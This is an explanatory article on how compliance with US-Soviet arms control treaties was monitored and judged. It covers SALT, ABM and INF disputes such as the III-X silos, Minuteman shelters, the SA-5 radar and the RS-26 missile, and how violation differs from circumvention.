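# Treaty ambiguity and technical anomalies mistaken for deliberate cheating

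## How compliance with an arms treaty is monitored and judged

In arms control treaties, states agree to limit the number, kind or use of certain weapons. Compliance is hard to judge because states keep their weapons secret and each party has to find out largely for itself what the others are doing. Governments have often accused treaty partners of cheating, and some of those accusations were right. Others arose from a term the negotiators had left undefined, a disputed measurement or an observation that nobody had yet explained. Many of the best documented disputes were between the United States and the Soviet Union after 1972, under a few treaties.

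### The treaties in outline

On 26 May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). One of them, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited defences against long-range missiles. Each side could defend two areas, its capital and one field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each (State Department, 1972). A 1974 protocol reduced the two areas to one. The treaty also restricted large radars, which could have served as the base for a nationwide defence. It was in force from October 1972 until the United States withdrew in June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

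The second text, the Interim Agreement, froze construction of land-based offensive missile launchers for five years and capped the number of launchers in submarines. The United States then had 1,054 land-based launchers and estimated that the Soviet Union had about 1,618.

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It replaced the freeze with an equal ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers on each side, falling to 2,250, and set lower limits for missiles that carried several warheads. Each side could test and deploy only one new type of light long-range missile. The United States never ratified the treaty, which later determined what it could mean to accuse a side of violating it.

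The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 cut long-range forces in three phases over seven years and capped the combined payload of each side's missiles, according to the text reproduced by Equipo Nizkor. Both treaties allowed each side to send inspectors onto the other's territory. Under the earlier SALT agreements, each party had to monitor the other from outside its territory.

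### What the treaties limited and what the parties could see

Most of these disputes centre on the intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM. NTI's *SALT II* (1979), which reproduces the treaty text, defines an ICBM as a land-based missile with a range above 5,500 kilometres, the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union. An ICBM carries one or more re-entry vehicles, the shells that protect the warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere. If the missile can aim several re-entry vehicles at separate targets, they are called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs.

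Launch-weight and throw-weight are two measures of a missile's size. Launch-weight is the weight of the fully loaded missile at launch. Throw-weight is the weight of its useful load: the re-entry vehicles, the mechanism that aims and releases them, and any devices for getting past missile defences. A missile with more throw-weight can carry more or heavier warheads.

A photograph of a closed silo does not show the properties of the missile inside. Sidney Graybeal, who had worked on Soviet missiles at the CIA before he joined the SALT negotiations, explained in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that American planners had turned in about 1966 from limiting missiles to limiting launchers because launchers were easier to monitor. As a result, analysts had to use other evidence to determine the missile's properties.

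Much of that evidence came from telemetry, the radio signals that a missile sends during a test flight so that its engineers can monitor its performance. Anyone with a receiver in the right place can record these signals, and analysts can work out some of the missile's properties from them. In SALT II the parties also used counting rules to avoid some of the work. Once either side had tested a missile type with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as carrying them, whether or not it did.

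Satellites, radars, seismometers and listening posts of this kind are called national technical means. They are a state's own instruments, which it uses to monitor other states without entering their territory. In *The Faces of Verification* (1977), Robert Perry of the Rand Corporation traced the phrase to "existing means of detection", an expression used in test-ban talks in 1961. The Soviet Union contributed the word "technical". The United States officially pressed for on-site inspection until 1970, and the Soviet Union usually answered that inspection was an excuse for espionage. The two sides got around this dispute by relying on their own instruments.

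Neither government said officially what the phrase covered. Soviet negotiators insisted that permitted means differed from espionage, but no treaty defined the difference, and Perry thought Moscow might one day declare some American instrument to be espionage.

The ABM Treaty, the Interim Agreement and SALT II set out the same three rules in almost the same words. Each side must use its national technical means in keeping with international law, must not interfere with the other side's, and must not use deliberate concealment that impedes verification. The third rule does not require either side to change "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". This exemption protected ordinary shipyard and building work, but it also gave each side a ready defence when the other complained about a cover or a shed.

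### From an observation to a finding

The State Department described the American procedure in a July 1979 report, *Compliance With SALT I Agreements*, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed with its hearing. A question starts when a sensor records something, such as new construction in a satellite photograph or an unfamiliar radar signal picked up by a listening post during a missile test. Intelligence analysts then compare the observation with the provisions of the agreement.

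To make that comparison, they have to know which texts are binding. The articles bind both sides, as do agreed statements, in which the two parties fix how to read a provision. A unilateral statement, in which one side declares its own reading, does not bind the other, and neither does anything a government tells its legislature about what it has signed. Graybeal told the senators bluntly that the "spirit of the agreement" was an American invention and that only the letter counted for the Soviets.

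If the analysis suggests a possible problem, it goes to a group of officials from several departments. In 1979 this was a working group under the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defence policy. A Defense Department paper attached to Connor's *SALT Compliance* (1976), a White House memorandum, describes an earlier version of the group in more detail. Its members came from the State and Defense Departments, the CIA, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the council's own staff, and only a few policy officials in each agency saw the intelligence. The group decided whether the facts raised a compliance question. Important matters, and those on which the members disagreed, went to a panel of their superiors. Lesser matters could go straight to the council's staff for the president's decision.

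The president decided in every case whether to raise the matter with Moscow. The decision depended on more than the facts, because confronting the other side reveals what one has seen, and perhaps how. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency openly asked whether exposing a violation was always worth the loss of an intelligence technique. Graybeal said he knew of no case in which the need for secrecy had stopped the United States from raising a question and defending its position, though it did affect how American officials put the question.

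He also distinguished monitoring from judging compliance, two tasks that are easily confused in a public dispute. Intelligence agencies monitor the other side and report what it is doing. Political officials decide whether the activity is a violation and how to respond. Instruments alone can't detect a violation, because that judgment depends on how people interpret both the evidence and the treaty's text.

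When the United States raised a question, the Soviet Union might offer an explanation, deny the activity, argue that the treaty did not cover it, or quietly stop. American officials could then close the matter, keep watching or press harder. The State Department's report covers eight questions that the United States raised under the 1972 agreements and six that the Soviet Union raised, several of which turned out to have innocent explanations.

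The process ends with a compliance finding, a government's formal judgment on whether another party has kept an agreement. Most compliance questions in the 1970s ended in private discussion, but in the 1980s findings became public documents. Congress required a report on Soviet compliance, and Ronald Reagan delivered it in January 1984. Each entry in the fact sheet published by the Reagan Library (1984) gives the status of the agreement, the obligation, the issue and the finding. The findings ranged from outright statements of violation to "probable" and "likely" violations. Even a firmly worded finding was one party's judgment of another. No court backed it, and the Soviet Union was free to reject it.

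### The Standing Consultative Commission

Most of these exchanges took place in the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), which the two governments created under Article XIII of the ABM Treaty and formally set up on 21 December 1972. Each side sent a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as it wanted. They met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could request an extra session. The United States requested one in early 1975, when it first raised compliance questions there.

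Article XIII charged the commission with considering questions of compliance "and related situations which may be considered ambiguous". The reference to ambiguous situations let a government ask about something it had seen without alleging a violation, and the other side could reply without first having to defend itself against an accusation. Each party could also volunteer information to reassure the other. The commission had further tasks, such as agreeing on procedures for dismantling weapons and discussing amendments, but it had no power to rule, so any question its members could not agree on stayed open.

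Under paragraph 8 of the regulations that the two commissioners signed in May 1973, neither side could publish the proceedings without the express consent of both commissioners. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner in 1979, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that privacy had made the talks unusually candid, but conceded that it conflicted with the American preference for openness. Graybeal, his predecessor, added that governments could discuss an ambiguous situation in the talks before outsiders concluded that the agreements were collapsing. He also maintained that the rule did not let either commissioner veto what a government released. The Soviet Union interpreted the rule more strictly, and in March 1978 objected when Washington published a paper on compliance.

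From late 1974, members of Congress and journalists charged that the Soviet Union was breaking the SALT agreements, but the public could not see the answers the Soviets had given because the record was confidential. The Defense Department prepared its 1976 paper partly for this reason, believing that support for the agreements required public confidence that both sides were keeping them.

### Legal obligations and political commitments

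Whether an act can be a violation depends on the agreement's legal status. A treaty in force creates a legal obligation. A political commitment is a public promise that governments expect one another to keep, but breaking it does not violate international law.

In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to put off its debate on SALT II. Under international law, both signatories still had to refrain from acts that would "defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty until they made clear that they would not become parties to it. This duty is narrower than the treaty itself, since a minor breach of one detailed rule need not defeat the purpose of the whole. The duty lapsed in 1981, when the United States made clear that it would not ratify, and only parallel promises remained. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that Carter had pledged in 1980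 to observe the treaty's terms as long as the Soviet Union did, Reagan said in 1982 that he would do nothing to undercut the SALT agreements on the same condition, and Moscow gave similar assurances.

The 1984 findings followed these distinctions closely. The findings also covered the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which European and North American states promised to notify one another of large military exercises.

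| Agreement | Status in January 1984 | What a breach would break |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | In force | A legal obligation |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Signed but unratified; neither side had ruled out ratification | The legal duty not to defeat its object and purpose |
| SALT II, acts before 1981 | Signed, ratification pending | The legal duty not to defeat its object and purpose |
| SALT II, acts after 1981 | The United States had declined to ratify | A political commitment |
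| Helsinki Final Act | A political document from the start | A political commitment |

The legal status of the same Soviet practice could therefore depend on when it occurred. The administration found that Soviet encryption of missile telemetry violated a legal obligation before 1981 and a political commitment afterwards. It called both "violations", although only the first, if the finding was correct, broke a binding obligation. The remedy also differed, because each side had made its political commitment conditional on the other's restraint. The natural response to a breach was to withdraw one's own commitment, and in May 1986 Reagan announced that the SALT limits would no longer guide American decisions about nuclear forces.

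### Where the process can fail

The procedure can go wrong at the treaty text, the measurement, the explanation or the inference about motive. In the Interim Agreement, the parties restricted launchers for "heavy" missiles without agreeing on what made a missile heavy, so no amount of good intelligence could have settled whether a particular missile counted as heavy.

Even when a treaty's text is clear, measurements can be sparse or inexact. One of the 1984 findings depended on the ratio between the weight of a re-entry vehicle and the throw-weight of its missile, and the United States had usable data from only one test flight. A true explanation may also be impossible to check when it is given. In 1973, Soviet officials said that certain new silos were launch-control posts, but Washington could not confirm it at the time. Perry worried about the opposite danger, that a democracy would be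 unable to decide how to respond to small and ambiguous signs of real cheating.

Motive is the hardest of the four to establish, because no sensor records it. Graybeal suggested weighing what a country would gain by cheating against the delays, the expense, the less reliable weapon that results from restricted testing, and the risk of discovery. By early 1976 the Soviet Union had missed a deadline for dismantling 41 old missile launchers. This was the only clear violation Graybeal knew of under the 1972 agreements and their procedures, and Soviet officials had admitted the delay before the Americans could raise it.

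## Violation, circumvention and use of a loophole

A government that accuses another of cheating may mean that the other broke a treaty, found a way around it, or did something the treaty allows. The law treats these acts differently, but official lists often don't distinguish them. In February 1984 Senator James McClure put a list of ten Soviet "violations and circumventions" of the Interim Agreement into the Congressional Record (McClure 1984, *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements*). The list did not separate violations from circumventions, and one entry concerned Brezhnev's pledge not to build mobile ICBMs, a pledge that was not in the agreement.

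### Five kinds of act

A violation is an act that breaks a binding obligation, whether or not it was deliberate. To test for one, an analyst identifies the obligation, checks that it was in force at the time and compares the act with the obligation's wording.

Circumvention complies with the wording of a treaty but defeats its purpose. To establish circumvention, an analyst has to show that the act breaks no provision, identify a purpose that both parties shared, and show that the act defeats it. Identifying a shared purpose is usually the hardest step, because governments often sign the same text for different reasons.

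A loophole is a gap or exemption in the text that permits what one party thought was forbidden. A state can use one without defeating the treaty's purpose. The Interim Agreement, for example, froze fixed land-based launchers but not mobile ones. Deploying a handful of mobile ICBMs would have used that loophole, while deploying several hundred might have made the freeze pointless, which would have been circumvention.

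Accusers often also cite breaches of political commitments. In March 1982 Brezhnev announced that the Soviet Union would stop completing launch sites for its SS-20 intermediate-range missiles in Europe, and American officials later reported that construction had continued until November 1983. If they were right, the Soviet Union broke a public promise but did not violate a treaty.

The other is disregard of a unilateral statement. On 20 May 1972 the American delegation declared that it would consider the deployment of mobile ICBMs inconsistent with the objectives of the Interim Agreement (Heritage Foundation, *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, 1978). The Soviet Union had not accepted this reading, so deploying such missiles would have gone against American wishes but would not have violated the agreement.

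### The law of treaties

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the general rules. Neither superpower had ratified it by 1984, but both regarded it as a statement of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a convention.

Article 31 requires states to interpret a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The purpose therefore helps to decide what an unclear word means, but it does not create obligations that the text lacks. Article 18, which sets out the duty that applied to SALT II until 1981, gives purpose a larger role, but only while ratification is pending.

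Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a material breach as an unjustified repudiation of a treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. If one party to a bilateral treaty commits a material breach, the other may suspend or terminate the treaty. A minor violation does not give it that right, and on the ordinary reading of the article a circumvention doesn't either, because it violates no provision.

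Negotiators can make circumvention a violation by prohibiting it in the treaty. In Article XII of SALT II, each party undertook not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". But the clause gives no test for recognising circumvention, so the parties would still have had to agree on the treaty's purpose. SALT II never entered into force, so they never had to apply the clause as binding law.

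### The RS-26 missile

The Russian RS-26, also called Rubezh, shows how one missile can be called a violation, a circumvention and use of a loophole. A land-based missile with a range above 5,500 kilometres, the INF Treaty's upper limit, was an ICBM, which Russia could keep within the limits of New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear forces.

In May 2012 Russia fired the new missile from Plesetsk in northern Russia to the Kamchatka Peninsula. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russian Missile Test Creates Confusion and Opposition in Washington* (2013) gives the distance as 5,800 kilometres. The commander of Russia's missile forces later said only that it was over 5,600. Russia then flew the missile twice on a much shorter route from Kapustin Yar, near the Caspian Sea. The June 2013 test covered about 2,050 kilometres.

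The legal result depends on how the INF Treaty measured range. For a cruise missile, the treaty counted the distance it could fly before running out of fuel. For a ballistic missile such as the RS-26, it counted the greatest distance to which a party had tested it, as Schneider (2014) explains in *Confirmation of Russian Violation and Circumvention of the INF Treaty*. One flight beyond 5,500 kilometres therefore made the missile an ICBM, and later short flights could not reclassify it as an intermediate-range missile.

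The tests were lawful under this rule. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they were not very unusual either, since Russia used the shorter route to test warheads against missile defences and had flown an older ICBM along it in June 2012. The US Navy had once fired a Trident II, a submarine missile with a range well over 7,400 kilometres, to a distance of only 2,200 kilometres, and nobody concluded that it was an intermediate-range weapon. The Defense Department wrote to Congress in August 2012 that the INF Treaty did not apply to the new Russian missile, but that was before either of the short flights.

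Anyone who calls the RS-26 a violation of the INF Treaty has to dispute the facts of the first flight. Schneider, an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy and a critic of Russia's compliance record, raised the possibility that the missile did not fly beyond 5,500 kilometres, or that Russia flew one type of missile in 2012 and another on the shorter route. Two former State Department officials, John Bolton and Paula DeSutter, wrote that all three successful flights were of intermediate range, which contradicts the published distances. Schneider also raised a possible violation of New START, which allowed launchers for deployed submarine missiles only on submarines. Some Russian newspapers described the RS-26 as a land-based version of the Bulava, a submarine missile, but Russian officials described it as a development of the land-based Yars.

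The argument for circumvention rests on the Russian account of the tests, in which the missile carried a single re-entry vehicle on its long flight, although Russia said it would eventually carry several. A heavier load shortens a missile's range. Pavel Podvig, an independent specialist on Russian nuclear forces, suggested that 5,800 kilometres might be close to the missile's maximum, and Schneider inferred that it might not reach 5,500 with its full load. US Air Force intelligence gave its range as more than 5,500 kilometres, while the other land-based Russian ICBMs in the comparison had ranges of at least 9,000. On this view, Russia had built a successor to the SS-20, which the INF Treaty had eliminated, and flown it once with a light load so that it would exceed the treaty's upper limit of 5,500 kilometres.

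The RS-26's ability to hit Europe does not prove circumvention, because any ICBM can be fired at a nearer target and the parties knew that when they signed the INF Treaty. Circumvention is the right word if the RS-26 could not serve as an ICBM with the warheads it was built to carry, since it would then have been an intermediate-range missile in practice. Russia never published the figure that would settle this. In November 2024, five years after the treaty ended, Russia fired an intermediate-range missile called Oreshnik at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and the Pentagon said that it was based on the RS-26. That makes circumvention more likely, since the design evidently suited the shorter role, but it is not evidence of a violation in 2012.

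### The General Advisory Committee's seventeen breaches

The largest attempt to sort Soviet conduct under these labels came from the General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament, a panel of private citizens appointed by the president. At Reagan's request, it spent a year reviewing Soviet behaviour from 1958 to 1983. It delivered a classified report in December 1983, and the White House released a summary in October 1984 under pressure from conservative Republican senators, according to *Time*'s *A report on arms infractions*. In his covering letter, published by the Reagan Library (1984), Reagan noted that no government agency had formally reviewed or approved the Committee's methods or conclusions.

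The Reagan Library's *GAC (General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament) Report* contains the summary and parts of the classified version. The Committee examined 26 agreements and found no compliance questions about roughly half of them. Under the others, and under unilateral Soviet commitments, it listed 17 "material breaches" it considered highly probable or certain and 15 other activities it considered suspicious. It labelled 11 of the 17 as violations or probable violations, four as breaches of unilateral commitments and two as circumventions.

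The Committee could call all of these material breaches only because it used the term more broadly than Article 60 does. It had some legal support for including breaches of unilateral commitments, since the International Court of Justice had held in 1974 that a public declaration can bind a state that intends to be bound. It had less support for including circumventions, which it had itself defined as practices "not in explicit violation" of an agreement's terms.

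Steven Miller, who taught defence studies at MIT, objected that the report contained only a few allegations of actual cheating. He wrote in *SALT Shakers* (1985) that most of it concerned circumventions or changes to military plans that the Soviet Union had announced but never promised by treaty. He was wrong by the Committee's own labels, which classed 11 of the 17 entries as violations, but the Committee used that label for alleged breaches of agreements with very different legal standing. The table sorts the entries by the strongest obligation each one involved.

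| Basis of the allegation | Subjects | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in force | Radioactive debris from nuclear tests; biological weapons; aircraft carriers in the Turkish Straits; concealment; a movable ABM radar; surplus missile launchers; the Krasnoyarsk radar | 7 |
| Treaty signed but not in force | Mines and incendiary weapons in Afghanistan; SS-16 missiles | 2 |
| Political commitment | Notice of military exercises; the SS-25 missile | 2 |
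| Unilateral Soviet commitment | Nuclear testing in 1961–62; missiles in Cuba in 1962; missile submarines in Cuba; SS-20 launch sites | 4 |
| Circumvention | Chemical weapons used against states outside the Geneva Protocol; SS-17 and SS-19 missiles | 2 |

Seven of the 17 entries therefore alleged a violation of an agreement in force. Miller was right that these were a minority, though seven serious allegations are more than "a few".

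The entry on chemical weapons shows that the label can depend on a single legal question. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war, but when the Soviet Union ratified it in 1928, it reserved the right not to be bound towards states outside the protocol. The Committee believed that Soviet forces had used lethal chemicals in Afghanistan and supplied chemical and toxin weapons for use in Laos and Cambodia. Because none of the victims' states was a party, the Committee found no breach of the protocol's explicit terms and called the conduct a circumvention. It treated the supply of toxins separately, as a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. Reagan's report of January 1984, which McClure reprinted, found that much the same conduct violated customary international law as codified in the protocol. The two reports agreed about the facts and differed over the law,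 though other scientists later disputed the evidence for toxin weapons.

### Whether a pattern proves bad faith

The accusers disagreed with critics who wanted each case judged separately. In 1978 the Heritage Foundation argued that the ambiguities in SALT I were deliberate, since they protected weapons that the Soviet Union was already developing. It also argued that legal disputes over details obscured what the conduct revealed about Soviet intentions. The Committee described a pattern of seeking military advantage "through selective disregard" of arms control duties. Reagan wrote of a "continuing pattern of Soviet violations" in a 1987 directive, which appears in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*.

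If a state's supposed mistakes all bring it military benefits, they are less likely to be mistakes. But using loopholes is weak evidence that a state will break clear rules, because a government that treats only the letter of a treaty as binding will use every gap and may still obey every clear prohibition. American negotiators knew that the Soviet Union read treaties this way. Soviet conduct where the text was clear is therefore a better test of bad faith.

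*Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005), a review of American compliance reports, counts the Krasnoyarsk radar as a clear violation. The radar led to a debate in Washington in 1988 over whether to declare a material breach. The review also recounts that in 1990 the United States discovered SS-23 missiles, a type banned by the INF Treaty, in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. The Soviet Union had not declared the 72 missiles, and Washington concluded that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith. However, American negotiators had not asked about such arrangements, partly because they did not want to discuss West Germany's Pershing missiles.

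Other evidence points the opposite way. The Committee had written that Soviet nuclear tests "strongly" suggested repeated violations of the 150-kiloton limit, but the United States withdrew its charge in 1990. By Hafemeister's account, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the INF Treaty, and most of its violations of that treaty were sloppy paperwork or disagreements about procedure.

The Committee found compliance mainly in agreements on preventing accidents and limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, and breaches mainly in those that restricted Soviet weapons. This pattern would appear if the Soviet government cheated when it stood to gain, but it would also appear if the disagreements were honest, because limits on weapons contain the most technical definitions and cover the equipment that states most want to hide.

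The Committee reasoned that in most cases Moscow could easily have disproved a false allegation, so it counted Moscow's failure to do so against it. But a secretive government may say just as little when it is innocent. The Committee also concluded that the late dismantling of missile launchers in 1976 was probably a deliberate challenge to American monitoring, and wrote that the Soviets had admitted the excess "upon U.S. inquiry". In fact, as even the Heritage Foundation reported, they had admitted it before the United States asked, which is odd behaviour for a government testing whether it would be caught.

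Its treatment of unilateral statements is weaker still. The Committee conceded that these statements do not bind the other side, yet found that the Soviet Union had breached its duty of good faith by disregarding all six that the United States made in SALT I. In the dispute over heavy missiles, the Soviet delegation had openly rejected the American definition, so it had not misled anyone about its position. One of the Committee's members, Colin Gray, had written in 1975 that the SS-19 violated only "a unilateral American understanding". Nine years later the Committee listed the same missile as a circumvention because it defeated the "stated U.S. object and purpose" of the agreement. That was one party's aim and not necessarily the treaty's.

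## Suspicious silos and covers that had innocent explanations

In the simplest compliance disputes, both sides agree on what the treaty prohibits and only the facts are in doubt. One side sees something that could be either a violation or harmless, and private questions and further observation may show which it is. The SCC handled several disputes roughly like this between 1973 and 1979, though not all of them ended with an explanation that both sides could check.

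### The launch-control silos

Article I of the Interim Agreement prohibited both sides from starting to build additional fixed land-based ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. In 1973 American analysts found new silos of an unfamiliar design under construction at several Soviet missile sites. American officials called them III-X silos. The Heritage Foundation put their number at about 150, in missile fields along the Trans-Siberian railway. If each had held a missile, the Soviet land-based missile force would have grown by about 9 per cent.

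Soviet officials said the silos were hardened launch-control posts, built to withstand a nearby nuclear explosion and house the crews and equipment that fire missiles from other silos. If so, Article I did not apply, because it limited only launchers.

This was hard to check from outside. According to the Heritage Foundation, the new silos were cylindrical like missile silos, with doors that could be blown off and suspension equipment of the type found in launchers. Some resemblance was natural, since a control post and a missile both need protection from blast and ground shock. The doors were more suspicious because a control crew, unlike a missile, does not have to leave its silo at once.

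The two sides discussed the silos in 1975 and 1976 while American intelligence agencies kept observing them. The United States closed the matter in early 1977 on the basis that the silos were in use as control posts. In a 1979 report, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed, the State Department wrote that further intelligence had led the United States to accept the Soviet explanation. The department did not publish the evidence, so outsiders had to trust its judgement. But even the Heritage Foundation, which doubted many of the department's other conclusions, thought it implausible that Moscow would install 150 illegal missiles knowing it could not hide so large a programme.

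The Heritage Foundation still questioned whether the Soviet Union had dismantled its old control posts, since otherwise the new silos might have some other purpose. It also worried that crews could convert the silos into launchers with little warning. The American finding could not rule out a later conversion, because it concerned how the Soviet Union was using the silos at the time. The State Department said it would keep watching.

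The case stayed open for almost four years, during which the suspicion became politically useful. In an early 1975 conversation with Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger, the record of which is in the Ford Library, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger listed the silos among four compliance issues they needed to discuss. He complained that Senator Henry Jackson was using loopholes and ambiguities in the first agreement to build a case against the Vladivostok accord, the outline for SALT II that the two governments had agreed on in November 1974.

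### The shelters over Minuteman silos

The Soviet Union had a similar complaint about American silos. From 1962 to 1972, American crews building or modernising Minuteman ICBM silos covered them with shelters of 300 or 700 square feet to keep out the weather. In 1973, when they began a programme to modernise and harden the silos, they switched to prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet (250 square metres). Between four and twelve were in place at any time, and each stayed up for ten days to four weeks, depending on the weather.

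Soviet officials argued that this was deliberate concealment, which Article V of the Interim Agreement prohibited. The United States replied that the shelters served only to protect the work from the weather. The article exempted current construction practices, which gave the American position some support because American crews had used shelters for a decade. But the new shelters were almost four times as large as any before them and appeared only after the agreement was in force. Graybeal, the first American commissioner, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he considered this the only real and legitimate Soviet complaint.

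A satellite could photograph a silo before and after crews worked on it, but it could not show what they had done under a shelter in between. So in early 1977, after both sides had confirmed that neither should cover ICBM silos with shelters that impeded verification, the United States reduced the size of its shelters by almost half. Soviet officials said that the smaller shelters still obstructed their view, and the United States replied that it had always complied and would do no more.

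In November 1978 the Soviet delegation to the SALT II talks raised the shelters again, with a stronger argument. The two sides now had to distinguish launchers for the Minuteman III, which carried MIRVs, from launchers for the Minuteman II, which did not, and the shelters made this harder. The United States stopped using them in May 1979. In a common understanding attached to SALT II, both sides then agreed not to cover ICBM silos with shelters that impeded verification.

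The United States also complained about Soviet covers. In 1974 it observed a substantial increase in concealment around Soviet strategic weapons programmes. The Heritage Foundation reported canvas and planking over parts of a submarine yard at Severomorsk, on the Kola Peninsula, and said that Moscow defended such covers as a standard practice that predated SALT I. By early 1975 American analysts had concluded that the concealment was no longer expanding, though the Heritage Foundation pointed out that it had not necessarily stopped. In early 1977 the United States also objected to a large net over a silo at a missile test range, because it could hide an illegal increase in the silo's dimensions. Soviet officials replied that the Interim Agreement did not apply to this activity, but they later removed the net. Both governments defended their own covers as ordinary practice while suspecting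 the other's, and both removed some of their own without admitting a violation.

In a smaller dispute, the Soviet Union asked in early 1975 about 177 launchers for Atlas and Titan I missiles, which the United States had deactivated by the end of 1966. The United States had never dismantled them to the standard it now demanded of the Soviet Union, and Buchheim, Graybeal's successor, conceded that some were substantially intact. But many were no longer in military hands, and Senator Frank Church knew of one in Idaho that held pesticides. American officials supplied information and photographs, and the discussion ended in mid-1975. Graybeal suspected that the Soviets had raised the question partly to balance American complaints with one of their own.

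### The SA-5 radar

The Soviet Union had deployed the SA-5, an anti-aircraft missile, around some 110 urban areas. If engineers could have upgraded it to intercept ballistic missiles, the country would have had the beginnings of the nationwide defence that the ABM Treaty prohibited. Article VI therefore barred both sides from giving air-defence equipment that capability or testing it "in an ABM mode".

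In 1973 and 1974 American observers found signs that an SA-5 radar had tracked ballistic missiles as they re-entered the atmosphere on their way to a test range. This could have been a step towards upgrading the SA-5, a way to collect data for a new system, or range instrumentation, in which engineers use a radar to record precisely how a test missile flies. A radar tracks missiles in much the same way for all three purposes.

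The treaty did not define an ABM mode. In a unilateral statement of April 1972, the United States had said it would count a radar as tested in this mode if, for example, the radar took measurements of a target vehicle during re-entry, but it had exempted radars used for range safety or instrumentation. When the United States raised the question in early 1975, Soviet officials denied any test in an ABM mode and observed that the treaty did not limit the use of radars for these two purposes. Graybeal recalled that they had mentioned the American statement, and he thought the statement might have hurt the American case.

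The tracking stopped shortly afterwards. Before the SA-5 could intercept ballistic missiles, it would have needed many more tests, of a different kind, and visible changes to its other components. Analysts had looked for these signs and found none. This was good evidence that the Soviet Union had not built a hidden missile defence, but it did not explain why the radar had tracked the missiles. The Heritage Foundation wrote that more than a dozen tests had taken place before the American complaint, enough to collect the data the Soviets wanted. The Soviets may have stopped because they had finished, but they may also have only been recording their own tests and stopped to end the dispute.

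### The late dismantling of old launchers

The fourth case was a real violation. Under the Interim Agreement, the Soviet Union could have more than 740 launchers in submarines only if it retired older launchers. The Standing Consultative Commission's (1974) procedures required dismantling of an old launcher to begin by the day the replacement submarine started its sea trials and, for ICBM launchers, to be complete within four months. At silo sites, crews had to remove the doors, launch tubes and other equipment and then leave the silo open for six months, which gave satellites time to photograph it.

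By about 1 March 1976, the Soviet Union should have finished dismantling 51 launchers. The CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* (1976) counted only eight. In early April, Soviet officials admitted the delay, gave technical reasons for it, and promised to finish the remaining 41 by 1 June. They also accepted an American demand that no more replacement submarines begin sea trials until then. On 1 June, they declared that all 51 launchers had been dismantled or destroyed under the agreed procedures.

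The State Department later wrote that the Soviet Union had met both conditions, but the CIA had been more cautious in October 1976. By then 67 launchers were due, and the agency was confident that at least 39 met every requirement. Work on another 20 was essentially complete, but crews had not removed some of the equipment and dismantled parts from the sites. Since 39 is fewer than 51, the 1 June declaration was probably inaccurate under a strict application of the procedures. In substance, however, the two sides' counts were close, since the Soviets had claimed in late September to have finished work on 61 launchers and the CIA counted 59 as fully or essentially complete.

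In September 1979 the columnist Jack Anderson called the June declaration an outright lie. The CIA's count partly supports him, but it doesn't establish whether Soviet officials lied or ignored the leftover equipment. He was wrong to charge that the Soviet Union had broken the limit of 740 by August 1975. Raymond McCrory of the CIA told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that passing 740 only created a duty to dismantle older launchers, and that work on 34 of them had already begun. The Soviets had also reported being 23 launchers above that number when American intelligence expected them to report six, and the Soviet figure was correct. It is unlikely that they would have reported so many more than the Americans had detected if they were trying to hide an excess.

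Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether missing the deadline had also broken the agreement itself. McCrory left the legal question to others but said there was no evidence that the Soviet Union had ever had too many operational launchers. Graybeal answered that the procedures were as binding as any other international agreement. The delay was therefore a violation, but it gave the Soviet Union no extra missiles it could fire.

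### The critics and the commissioners

Melvin Laird, a former secretary of defense, wrote in *Reader's Digest* that the Soviet Union had "repeatedly, flagrantly, and indeed contemptuously" violated its treaties. The Heritage Foundation argued more carefully that the State Department had explained away one incident after another without asking what they revealed together about Soviet attitudes. It also argued that the Soviets may have stopped some activities only because they had already learned what they needed.

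Graybeal replied that Laird had stretched the facts. He said the Soviets had tested American resolve but, to his knowledge, had not violated the two agreements. Buchheim replied in writing that every Soviet practice the United States had questioned had either stopped or turned out, on better information, to be no cause for concern, and that none had affected the strategic balance.

Both men were defending a body they had led, and Buchheim's formula combines two different results. Better information largely cleared the Soviet Union in the silo case. In the radar and net cases, the activity stopped but its purpose remained uncertain, so the critics were right that closing a case did not prove innocence. That does not mean the SCC excused Soviet conduct, since it had no power to rule. The United States also got most of what it wanted in these cases, which a public accusation might not have achieved.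 Buchheim said that the Soviets would tolerate even the word "cheating" in a private session but reacted badly to it in public.

Senator John Glenn argued that a president who had campaigned for a treaty would be reluctant to report violations of it. Graybeal thought that such a president would have more reason to raise a question early, because an unanswered suspicion would eventually destroy support for the agreement.

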